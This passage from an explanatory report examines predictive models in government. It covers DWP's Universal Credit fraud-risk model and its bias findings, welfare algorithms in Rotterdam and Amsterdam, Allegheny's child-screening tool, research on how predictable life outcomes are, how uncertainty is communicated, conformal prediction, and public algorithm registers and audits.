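| People reporting an illness | Others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model performed worst for older people. It referred claimants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group were correct a little over half as often as its referrals of the younger group. The referral figure for people aged 66 and over was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of cases.

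Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as accurate as referrals of UK nationals. But the model referred non-UK nationals so much more often that those with honest requests were still more than twice as likely to face a check as UK nationals with honest requests. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK, inspected the system and was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Both findings can be true because other details of a claim may correlate with nationality.

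DWP's treatment of couples is less convincing. It calls their result "good" because both numbers are below 1, but the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and those referrals were right only a quarter as often. The test is based only on whether each number is above or below 1, so couples pass even though the model refers them far too often.

DWP tested only age, one of the nine characteristics that equality law protects, because too few of the people flagged had answered its equality questions. The published tests therefore don't show whether the model over-refers people of a particular ethnicity. An internal analysis from February 2024, which campaigners obtained under freedom of information law, had already found differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.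 Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. DWP concluded that there was minimal concern of discrimination and that it would keep using the model and retrain it.

### What the auditors found

In 2025 the National Audit Office (NAO) reported that the model had saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022. All of DWP's counter-fraud work saved an estimated £4.5 billion in the three years to March 2025, so the model contributed about 0.1% of the total. Over a similar period, a team that DWP built up to around 6,000 people reviewed 1.15 million existing Universal Credit claims and saved an estimated £581 million, roughly £500 per claim. The gap between the model's savings and the team's is very large, though the comparison is crude because a review can stop a wrong payment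 that would have continued for years, while an advance is paid once.

The NAO's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) found that savings from data analytics across government had been modest compared with the losses from fraud and error, and that departments had not always provided enough staff to review the payments their tools flagged. Of 14 public-sector examples, 11 looked for wrong payments after they had been made. DWP's model looks for them before payment, which the auditors consider potentially more cost-effective.

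A year later, NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026) showed that Universal Credit overpayments had fallen from 9.7% to 8.5% of spending. Most of the fall was due to a drop in fraud over earnings, such as undeclared self-employment. A check on advances can do little about this kind of fraud. For the 38th year running, the auditor qualified DWP's accounts because of fraud and error.

According to the 2026 report, DWP overpaid an estimated £62 million in a year because it failed to account for income from other benefits, although its records show which benefits each claimant receives. That is about fourteen times what the model had saved in roughly three years. DWP could prevent these overpayments by making better use of those records, without prediction.

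### Five hundred flagged claims

DWP does not publish enough data to calculate how many honest people its model sends for checks, but an invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 300, or 3%, are wrong. Its model flags 500 claims, and 9% of those are wrong. The model finds errors three times as often as random checks would, but 455 of the claims it flags are correct.

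| | Model picks 500 | Random 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims found | 45 | 15 |
| Correct claimants checked | 455 | 485 |
| Wrong claims missed | 255 | 285 |

The model triples the number of wrong claims found, but 91% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. When only 3% of claims are wrong, even a good model mostly flags correct ones.

If each wrong claim costs £570, the size of an average advance, the model saves about £25,700 by finding 45 of them. The checks then save money overall if each costs less than about £51, compared with about £17 if claims were picked at random. So the model can make checks worth their cost when random checks would lose money, but this calculation leaves out the delay, paperwork and worry for the 455 claimants whose claims were correct. DWP's delay was short, with the typical payment arriving one day late for high-risk requests that staff approved.

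### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a much more intrusive model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Its inputs, about 315 in all, included caseworkers' impressions of people, and it learned from some 12,700 earlier investigations. The journalism group Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and reconstructed its scores, and Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes the result. Speaking limited Dutch or seeming shy to the social worker raised a person's score. People did not know whether they had a high score or why. The city stopped using the model after its own audit office raised concerns, at a time when the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made the public wary of such systems.

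Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. The city said its Smart Check model used only 15 data points and learned from past applications, and that an employee looked at each application it flagged. Based on its analysis of the model's bias, the city listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages.

According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's description of the reporting project, the model was biased in testing and the city revised it. The first version had wrongly flagged too many people with migrant backgrounds. The developers changed how much weight past cases had in training until the model wrongly flagged the groups at about the same rate. In 2023 the city ran the new version on about 1,600 live applications over three months. It wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city found that the system was neither fair nor effective and dropped the project.

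Amsterdam did most of what critics of Rotterdam had asked for. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city followed emerging best practice and spent heavily, but still ended up with a system it would not use. The live applicants differed from the past cases in the training data, so the correction fitted the old cases but not the new ones. The case also supports running a pilot, since the city found the problem by testing on 1,600 people instead of through years of investigations.

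### Screening calls about children

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score in child protection since 2016. When somebody phones to report a concern about a child, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches the county's records on the family, such as earlier reports, jail stays and mental health treatment. It then produces a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the county is to take the child into care within two years. A call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate. The county investigates the highest-scoring cases by default, but a supervisor can override this.

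*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County's Child Welfare Office* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Staff became somewhat better at identifying the children who turned out to need help, without investigating many more families, though part of this gain in accuracy faded over time. The gap between Black and white children in opened cases also narrowed.

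The best evidence for such tools comes from a randomised trial elsewhere in the United States, reported in Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025). The trial gave some child protection teams access to a similar score and withheld it from others, in decisions about 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by around 30% among the children whose cases went to teams with the score. The benefit seems to have come partly from how the score changed the teams' discussion of the rest of the report, since they did not simply investigate the highest scores. This is a single trial, but it measured harm to children, whereas most studies measure only whether the prediction came true.

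In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that if Allegheny had followed the tool's scores alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Gerchick and colleagues (2023) criticise the tool's use of facts that a parent cannot remove, such as a past jail stay or psychiatric treatment, which keep raising the family's score.

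Staff also caught some of the tool's mistakes during a period when a technical fault gave them wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Automation bias is a risk, but it is not inevitable when staff have other information and the authority to act on it.

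### Why errors are hard to see

A welfare agency learns whether a claim was wrong only if somebody checks it, whereas a highway agency can count the cars on a road it decided to build. In the invented example, staff check 500 claims and find 45 wrong ones. The other 255 wrong claims are among the 9,500 unchecked ones, and the agency's records list them as correct. If the agency retrains the model on those records, the model will learn to classify similar claims as safe.

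Random checks are the remedy, and DWP is right to run them, but they reveal little for the effort they take. Suppose the agency checks 400 random claims from the 9,500 that were not flagged. It should find about 11 wrong ones, but chance alone could easily make it 5 or 17, so its estimate of the total missed could be anywhere from about 100 to 400. The agency could not tell whether the model was finding a third of all errors or a tenth.

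Forecast errors in child protection are also hard to identify because the agency partly determines the outcome. Allegheny's tool predicts removal from home, which the county requests and a court approves, and nobody records abuse that goes unreported. Officials watch a family more closely once it is under investigation, so they are more likely to find something, which can make a high score look correct even if it was wrong. If a high score instead leads to a visit and help, and the child stays safely at home, the prediction looks wrong in the records. An analyst can't tell from that family's file whether the child was never in danger or the help prevented harm.

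A comparison group can show whether using a model helps, so the trial by Grimon and Mills is more useful than accuracy scores. Without a comparison group, an agency can only know how often its staff agreed with the model.

### Is prediction what is missing?

All these tools rest on the assumption that an agency would do better if it could predict better. The strongest evidence on how well anybody can predict individual lives comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Researchers had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth and collected nearly 13,000 variables about them by the time the child was nine. They invited others to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, hardship and eviction. Each team trained its model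 on half the families, and the organisers scored it on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

The score was R², the share of the variation between families that a model explains. Predicting the average for everyone scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

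More data may help with some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a model designed like a language model on the health and work records of millions of Danes. In a test group of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died, it correctly predicted whether a person died within four years about 78% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It did better than the methods it was compared with. But in the general population, far fewer than half of people that age die within four years, so most of the people it flagged would survive, for the same reason that most of the 500 flagged claims were correct.

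Even accurate predictions may add little to a decision. Wisconsin gives its middle schools a dropout risk score for each pupil. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the scores sort pupils well by risk. To see whether the scores helped pupils, they compared otherwise similar pupils just above and just below the cut-off for a higher-risk label. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect.

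The researchers also found a simpler way to choose whom to help. Because at-risk pupils are concentrated in certain schools and districts, the state could use information about schools alone and reach them about as efficiently as with individual predictions. Wisconsin already knew where its poor schools were, but it lacked enough effective help for their pupils.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) take the argument furthest in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They examine systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and use the prediction to make a decision about that person. They studied eight such systems, including Allegheny's, and argue that better engineering would not remove the problems. In their account, developers predict what the records contain instead of what matters, the people in the data differ from those the system will judge, life outcomes are hard to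 predict, and people have little means of contesting a forecast about themselves. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system does no harm before anyone uses it.

The argument applies fully to child protection but only partly to benefit checks. When a claimant asks for an advance, an employee can check whether the form contains a false statement, but nobody can check today whether a child will need care in two years. A claimant can also contest a fraud check with documents, which a family facing a forecast cannot do.

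Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, analyze mathematically whether an agency trying to reach the people in greatest need gains more from a slightly better model or from the capacity to see slightly more people. They test their analysis on German unemployment records.

In a simplified model, need and prediction both follow the normal distribution, and an agency that can see a tenth of its clients tries to find the worst-off tenth. With an R² of 0.20, about the best that the Fragile Families teams achieved, it reaches 29% of them. Raising R² to 0.25, a big improvement by the standards of this field, would bring that to 32%. At the original R², hiring enough staff to see 11.5% of clients would also bring it to 32%, and seeing 15% would bring it to 39%.

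Better prediction helps most when an agency has no model or is removing the last errors from a nearly perfect one. Even a crude model is much better than picking a tenth of people at random, which would reach only 10% of those in need. Most real systems fall between these extremes, where extra staff tend to be a better use of money unless they cost far more than data scientists. The NAO's finding that departments lacked staff to review the payments they had flagged is consistent with this.

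### The judgement that scores replace

None of this shows that officials do better without a score. Without one, they have to check claims at random, check every claim, or rely on staff judgement. DWP argues that asking every claimant for full evidence before paying an advance would slow down a million honest people. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared expert judgement with statistical formulas across 136 studies in medicine, psychology and other fields. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of studies. Experts get tired, and two of them often judge the same case differently.

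A model's scores are also easier to test for bias than staff judgment. DWP could measure how unevenly its model refers different age groups because every request has a recorded score. If staff had chosen requests by instinct, the same bias could have continued for years and nobody could have measured it. Rotterdam's model learned from cases that officials had chosen to investigate, so some of its bias probably came from them.

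Those advantages hold only if the model chooses better than staff would. DWP's figure of 2.9 does not show this, because it compares the model with random checks, not with choices by experienced employees. To test this, DWP could ask employees to pick a few thousand requests by hand, send them for review alongside the model's choices, and count how many of each turn out to be fraudulent.

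## What the public is told about uncertainty

Voters, councillors and journalists rarely see the record of errors behind a forecast. They see a published figure and sometimes a range, which can mean different things depending on who publishes it. The UN attaches probabilities to its population ranges, but the UK's Department for Transport attaches none to its 2022 national road traffic projections, in which traffic in England and Wales grows from 2025 to 2060 by 8% in the lowest scenario and 54% in the highest.

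| Forecast | Published range | Probability | Past errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN population projections | 80% and 95% intervals, plus high and low variants | For the intervals only | In outside researchers' back-tests |
| Australian Bureau of Statistics population projections | High, medium and low series | None | In outside researchers' comparisons |
| AEMO peak demand | 10%, 50% and 90% POE levels | Yes, if the scenario is right | In AEMO's separate yearly report |
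| PJM data centre demand | One figure for each zone and year | None | In PJM's separate yearly report, since 2026 |
| UK road traffic projections | Several scenarios | None | Not given as a margin on the scenarios |
| DWP score for Universal Credit advances | None | The score is itself a probability, which staff do not see | One ratio: about three times as much fraud found as in random checks |

Only DWP's score comes from machine learning. AEMO and PJM deserve credit for publishing their errors, but they do so in a separate document that readers of the forecast may not know about.

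### Why a high variant is not an upper limit

A variant is a projection with one or more assumptions changed. In the UN's high variant, women in every country have on average half a child more than in the medium variant. The half child is a convention, and it is the same for Niger as for South Korea. The chance that fertility will exceed the high variant differs from country to country, and the variant does not show that chance.

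Adding up high or low variants can also give the wrong range for the total. Suppose a state has 100 districts, each expecting 10,000 people, and forecasts for a district typically miss by 400 (one standard deviation). The top of each district's 80% interval is about 10,513, and the 100 tops add up to about 51,300 people more than the state's central forecast. If the errors are independent, many cancel, and the top of the state's 80% interval is only about 5,100 above the central forecast. If one cause, such as a closed border, pushes every district the same way, the larger figure is about right. High and low variants don't show which case applies.

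Outsiders can also check an interval by measuring how often outcomes fall within it. Publishers of variants don't state how often the outcome should fall between them, so no number of misses can prove the range wrong. Users still treat the highest and lowest variants as limits, and some decide what to build on that basis.

### How £4,300 lost its range

A range that analysts calculated can disappear before the figure reaches the public. In April 2016, two months before the referendum on leaving the European Union, the UK Treasury published an analysis of how leaving would affect the economy after 15 years under three possible trading arrangements. It estimated that with a negotiated trade deal, annual GDP per household would be £3,200 to £5,400 lower than if the country stayed, with a central figure of £4,300. Across all three arrangements, the estimated reduction ranged from £2,400 to £6,600.

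The headline of the Treasury's press release put the cost to households at £4,300 a year. George Osborne, the minister in charge, presented the analysis in front of a poster showing the same number. The analysts had done their part by including the ranges in the document's tables.

The headline left out both the range and the condition that Britain would sign a particular kind of trade deal. Many people also took GDP per household to mean household income, which is a different and smaller quantity, and a committee of MPs complained about that confusion the following month. The Treasury used conventional trade equations for this work, not machine learning, and a better model would not have put the range in the headline.

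### Incredible certitude

For more than a decade, Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University in the United States, has criticised exact predictions that the evidence cannot support, which he calls "incredible certitude". He writes in *Communicating uncertainty in policy analysis* (2019) that exact predictions of policy outcomes are routine and expressions of uncertainty are rare, although the predictions often rest on unsupported assumptions and limited data.

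Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, sorts unwarranted certainty in policy analysis into six kinds. Conventional certitude is a number that people accept because an official body always produces one. His main example is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of draft US laws. In March 2010, it estimated that a health care reform affecting most American patients, insurers and employers would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and it gave no range. Duelling certitudes are exact but contradictory answers published by rival analysts. In 2026, Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance* quoted Manski criticising both the mainstream and contrarian camps in the climate debate for duelling certitudes.

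Wishful extrapolation is the assumption that what held in one setting will hold in another. The UN's fertility model did something close to this when it applied a recovery seen mostly in Europe to East Asia, though the UN did publish intervals. The remaining kinds are advocacy presented as science, firm conclusions drawn from faulty logic, and media overreach, in which the news reports weak findings as settled facts.

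A finance ministry has to use one inflation figure in every department's budget, because the budgets would be inconsistent if each department chose its own point in the forecast range. The ministry can still publish the range next to the agreed figure. Without the range, nobody can judge whether that figure is too cautious or too bold.

Jessica Hullman told the US president's science advisers that officials present point estimates as truth because they always have, or because they think their audience expects it (*Advice for the government on communicating uncertainty*, 2022). In the UK, the Government Analysis Function lists official guidance for analysts on presenting uncertainty.

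### Testing the fear that a range costs trust

Many experts and officials also believe that admitting uncertainty makes people trust them less. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes scientists as often hesitant to share their doubts even with the decision-makers who need to know about them. The belief has some basis. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early study of environmental health risks in which about a third of people felt that discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40% did not think the government was telling the truth.

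The best-known test of this fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the number and a statement that it was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower.

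Readers then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust in the number averaged 4.52 when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Such gaps are usually compared using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. The drop in trust had a d of 0.17 for the range, which could be due to chance, and 0.75 for the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell only with the vague sentence, with a d of 0.28.

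Van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments to get more precise estimates. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly (d = 0.15) and trust in its source very slightly (d = 0.03). Saying that the number was uncertain, without saying by how much, lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. One experiment used migration figures, a divisive subject in Britain, and people reacted to the range in much the same way whether or not they disliked immigration.

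Wording affects how much readers trust a number and whether they notice that it is uncertain. Adding "estimated" before a number did not reduce trust, but readers did not notice the uncertainty. Trust in the number fell when a range appeared without its central figure or when the figure was followed by "±99,000", but not when the central figure was followed by a range in brackets.

In the BBC test, readers of a live news story in October 2019 saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate: 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or 3.9% with "between 3.7% and 4.1%" added. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range made the number seem a little less certain (d = 0.19) and had no detectable effect on trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. Respondents had chosen to take part, and they already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7.

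All of these were facts about the present, and people might react differently to uncertainty in a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested both during the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). In a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a hospital admission rate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7 and had no significant effect on trust in its source.

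In a later UK experiment, 2,309 people saw either the current number of deaths per day or a forecast for the following week. The forecast was 591, and some people also saw its range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the forecast or in the people who made it. A vague sentence about uncertainty again reduced trust in the number (d = 0.25).

This is good news for forecasters, but people who saw the range of 371 to 1,081 rated the forecast no more uncertain than people who saw only 591. Van der Bles and colleagues had similarly found that halving or doubling the width of a range barely changed readers' responses. Some people may keep their trust because they do not take in the range. However, *Communicating Data Uncertainty* (Galvão and Mitchell, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on UK economic growth figures in which numerical ranges brought people's expectations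 closer to the real uncertainty without lowering their trust.

Later reviews mostly agree. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had null results, and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Only seven studies were free of major flaws, and those alone also showed no overall effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that credibility rose slightly when communicators admitted gaps in knowledge (d = 0.09) and fell slightly when they reported disagreement among experts (d = −0.12).

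The findings are not all consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, reported that reactions vary with what people already believe. Most studies also used invented communicators. None of these experiments included an opposition politician quoting the worst end of the range on television, which is closer to what a minister fears.

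Publishing a range may also protect trust in forecasters when the outcome differs from their forecast. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a trial in which people received either a confident or an uncertain announcement about a vaccine and later learned that it worked less well than expected. Trust fell, but it fell less among those who had been told about the uncertainty at the start. In *When evidence changes*, an experiment with 800 people, Dries, McDowell and colleagues also found that stating uncertainty protected trust when a finding about a vaccine's side effects changed. A point forecast will nearly always be wrong by some amount, so public bodies that publish one see results that differ from what they announced every year.

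### A range for any model

A random forest or a neural network often produces a single number, and the agency that bought the model may not know how it works. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, puts an interval around any model's forecasts, using only the model's past errors. Those errors have to come from cases the model did not learn from, such as those in a back-test.

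Suppose a council has 19 such errors from its pupil forecasts. It drops the signs, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the 18th. If that error is 130 pupils and the new forecast is 1,000, the 90% interval runs from 870 to 1,130.

The reason is a matter of counting. If the new error comes from the same process as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20 errors. It has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th of the old ones, which is 90%. The general rule for n past errors is:

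place in the ranking = (n + 1) × stated probability, rounded up

With 19 past errors, a 95% interval has to use the council's largest error, because 20 × 0.95 is 19. With only 18 past errors, 19 × 0.95 is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, and there is no 19th error to use. The method can then guarantee only an infinitely wide interval. A 90% interval needs at least 9 past errors, and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

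The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the council might have had. For any one set, the true coverage could be higher or lower, with about a one in twelve chance of being below 80%.

Long-range planners rarely have 19 past forecast errors. An office that issues a 20-year forecast every year would need 38 years of records to check 19 of them. Those forecasts would overlap, so a single baby boom would affect many of the errors, and 19 forecasts that didn't overlap would take 380 years. The office could instead pool errors from many towns. That works for errors peculiar to each town, but a national fall in births affects all the towns at once, and a hundred errors may then contain little more information than one.

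None of the ranges in the table comes from conformal prediction. Its guarantee also depends on new errors being like past ones, which stops being true when conditions change. Suppose the council's errors have centred on zero with a standard deviation of 80 pupils, so that an interval of plus or minus 130 contains about 90% of outcomes. If births then fall in a way the model has never seen, and its forecasts become 100 pupils too high on average, the published range would stay the same but contain only about 64% of outcomes. If the forecasts became 200 too high, it would contain about 19%.

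Intervals can also have the right coverage overall but be unreliable in the areas where planning depends on them most. For example, a council might have 100 planning areas, of which 90 are stable and 10 have new estates. If its 90% intervals contain 95% of outcomes in the stable areas and 45% in the others, they contain exactly 90% overall. But the council would be building schools in the 10 areas with new estates, where the intervals miss more than half of outcomes.

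Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that widens a forecast's uncertainty interval after each outcome that falls outside it and narrows the interval slightly after each outcome that falls inside. It suits forecasts that operators can check within hours, such as electricity demand, but it cannot help with a 20-year forecast because it needs a steady supply of outcomes.

Attolico (2025), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting*, reviews a different technique for estimating current economic growth before the official figure comes out. The analyst repeatedly resamples past data in blocks, to keep neighbouring quarters together, and uses the spread of the results as a range for the estimate. Attolico argues that policy needs a measure of uncertainty as well as accuracy, and warns that models built from decision trees can do worse during shocks unless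 analysts limit their complexity. Like conformal prediction, resampling is less reliable when the future is unlike the past.

### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments now publish lists of the algorithms they use. In the UK, public bodies fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to explain how a tool works and why they use it. The government launched the standard in November 2021, after a scandal over an algorithm that estimated school exam grades during the pandemic. Central government later made it compulsory, and Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reported 125 by April 2026.

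Few of the register's entries are about forecasts. One page of its index, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists fifty entries, including a lot of chatbots and identity checks. The handful that predict something include tools for forecasting tides, the drift of objects at sea and the risk that a company will fail.

Three of the register's records for predictive tools differ in how much detail they give. One gives an error rate, but three records are too few to represent the whole register.

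DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* covers a model that flags messages from Universal Credit claimants who may be at risk of harm. In 2024 its precision was 15.3%, meaning that about 15 of every 100 flagged messages were urgent. Its recall, the share of urgent messages that it caught, was 79.7%. Readers can work out from these figures that for every 1,000 urgent messages, the model flags about 5,200 messages, of which about 4,400 are false alarms, and misses about 200 urgent ones. DWP explains that low precision is normal for such a rare event, but that doesn't address what happens to the urgent messages the model misses.

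DWP's record for its model of Universal Credit advances has no such figures, only the comparison with random checks. The department withholds 17 fields of the record, including the model's name, under a freedom of information exemption. It told the ICO, the regulator that rules on freedom of information disputes, that public bodies need not put anything in the register that the law lets them withhold. Secrecy has a purpose here, since a fraudster could use a list of the model's inputs, and publishing the recall might also reveal the odds of getting caught. But publishing how many honest people the model flags seems less likely to help a fraudster.

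The same record includes DWP's estimate that fraud and error on advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, or up to 7.5% of the £0.8 billion paid out. DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve the problem. Readers can't check this claim because the record gives no earlier estimate, and such a wide range is weak evidence for it.

The third record, the Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* entry, describes a tool for choosing which restaurants and food shops to inspect first. A boosted-tree model predicts each business's hygiene rating from about 120 pieces of data, including local demographics from the 2011 census. The entry includes no accuracy figure. The agency published it in February 2024, but it describes a 2022 trial as still under way. The following month, *Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024) reported that the agency had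 shelved the tool because of concerns that it could be biased against certain types of business.

Departments list the models behind the larger planning decisions separately, as business-critical models. The register from DfT, the transport ministry, includes the spreadsheets that supply population and economic figures for rail demand forecasts. DWP's *Business Critical Models in the Department for Work and Pensions* covers the models that collate its spending forecasts. Each entry consists of the model's name and a short description of what it does. To find out how wrong the benefit forecasts have been, readers have to look in the OBR's evaluation reports. Adding a column for the last few years' errors would take the departments very little work, because someone has already calculated many of them.

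## What auditors check, and what they find

Before a council acts on a forecast of 1,000 pupils, a colleague of the analyst can provide assurance by rerunning the spreadsheet and questioning the assumptions. Later, an outside auditor can audit the process, asking whether anyone did this, who signed off the forecast and whether the council considered the risk that it was wrong. Finally, someone can count the pupils who arrive. Only the count shows how accurate the forecast was, and a forecast that passed every earlier check can still be wrong. Audit offices in the UK, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States have examined government forecasts or AI systems, and most of their findings concern process.

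### Checks before use

In 2012, the UK government had to scrap a competition to run trains on the West Coast main line because of an error in the model it had used to compare bids. The National Audit Office put the unforeseen cost to taxpayers at £54 million. The Treasury commissioned a review of how departments check their models, and *The AQuA Book* followed in 2015. The Government Analysis Function published a revised edition in June 2025, partly because analysts had moved from spreadsheets to open-source software and machine learning.

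In the book, "shall" marks a rule without exceptions, and "should" marks one that an office may break if it explains why. All analysis shall have assurance from someone other than the analyst, and how independent that person needs to be depends on the stakes. A colleague from the next team may be enough for a small job, while a complex model behind a large decision may need outside experts or an external audit.

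Checking should be proportionate to the risk, which combines the harm an error would do with the chance of making one. Analysts can rarely reduce the harm, so extra checks mostly reduce the chance. An untried method needs more checking. Analysis that many people reuse, such as population projections, may also need more, because one error affects every decision that relies on it, even if each decision is small.

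The assumptions log is the most useful document for finding out why a forecast went wrong. For each assumption, it should give the effect on the result, how reliable the assumption is, who made it, when and why, and who approved it. A council's entry might record that analysts assumed 30 primary pupils for every 100 new homes, that this added 240 pupils to the forecast for 2030, that it was based on two estates finished in 2019, and that the head of school planning approved it. If the forecast turns out to be 200 pupils too high, a reviewer can compare that assumption with the number of pupils the new homes actually produced.

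A random forest has no such entry, because nobody specified the effect of new homes. For black box models like this, the book puts more weight on the model's design and on experts who can judge its outputs. The usual approach is to design the model with part of the data, validate it with another part and test the final version on data not used in either step. The analyst should also consider automatic checks that flag unexpected behaviour, a threshold or timetable for retraining, and review by an ethics committee or outside academics. Once the model is in use, the commissioner may receive regular reports on its "health", since a model can become less accurate as conditions change from those in its training data.

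These demands are weaker than they look, because much of the list covers things an analyst should "consider". An office that considers an automatic check and decides against it has complied. The choice of test data also matters more for forecasts than for most other models. If an analyst picks the test rows at random, the model will have learned from other rows for the same years and will look more accurate than it is. The analyst should hold back the latest years instead, as in a back-test.

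In 2023, the Department for Education found that its checks had missed an error in how it used forecast pupil numbers to work out school funding for 2024–25. It cut the amounts it had announced by about £370 million, investigated why the checks had missed it, and published an outside review. The Government Analysis Function now presents this as an example of how to respond to an error.

### What national auditors looked at

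The National Audit Office's 2014 study is now mainly of historical interest, but it examined forecasts directly, which most later audits of AI do not. It covered spending that departments plan in advance (£360 billion for 2015–16), but not benefits. Fewer than half of the impact assessments it analysed included a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the answer moves when an assumption changes. Only 39% of the analysts it surveyed thought that senior managers used forecasts effectively, and analysts worried about pressure to produce supportive rather than realistic figures. The Department for Transport had not challenged optimistic passenger forecasts for High Speed 1, the railway from London to the Channel Tunnel. The auditors estimated that taxpayers' support for the line could reach £10 billion.

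This evidence came largely from a survey, documents and the office's earlier reports on individual projects. The auditors concluded that there was too little information to assess the quality of departments' forecasting. Even comparing forecast and actual spending could mislead, because departments could move money around at the last minute to meet their year-end targets, which could make a forecast look accurate.

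The Netherlands Court of Audit had to write its own list of basic requirements for algorithms for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), because the government had none. Three of the nine algorithms met all of them. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.

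One of the nine was the Criminality Anticipation System, which the police use to forecast where and when the risk of incidents is high. The court found that the police did not check it for bias. Like the other findings, this one is about controls. Judging how good the forecasts are would require comparing them with the incidents that followed, and police records of incidents depend partly on where officers were patrolling.

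The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered many more systems in less depth. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had dropped. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals. They were more positive about the 141 systems they had dropped, saying that 82 had worked as well as expected or better. The organisations reported all these figures themselves, so the survey shows how much they knew about their systems, but not how accurate the systems were.

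In May 2026, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published detailed checks of two algorithms that select targets for inspection. The first check, in its audit of the justice ministry (*Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*), covers iTrechter, a police system that compares number plate data from motorway cameras with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a car matches, officers decide whether to stop it. Police staff build and revise the profiles, so the system may not use machine learning, but officers use its output much as they would use a risk score.

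The court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But for the team the court studied, the police did not record what the matches led to, so nobody could work out how many matches officers had followed up or how many of those had uncovered a crime.

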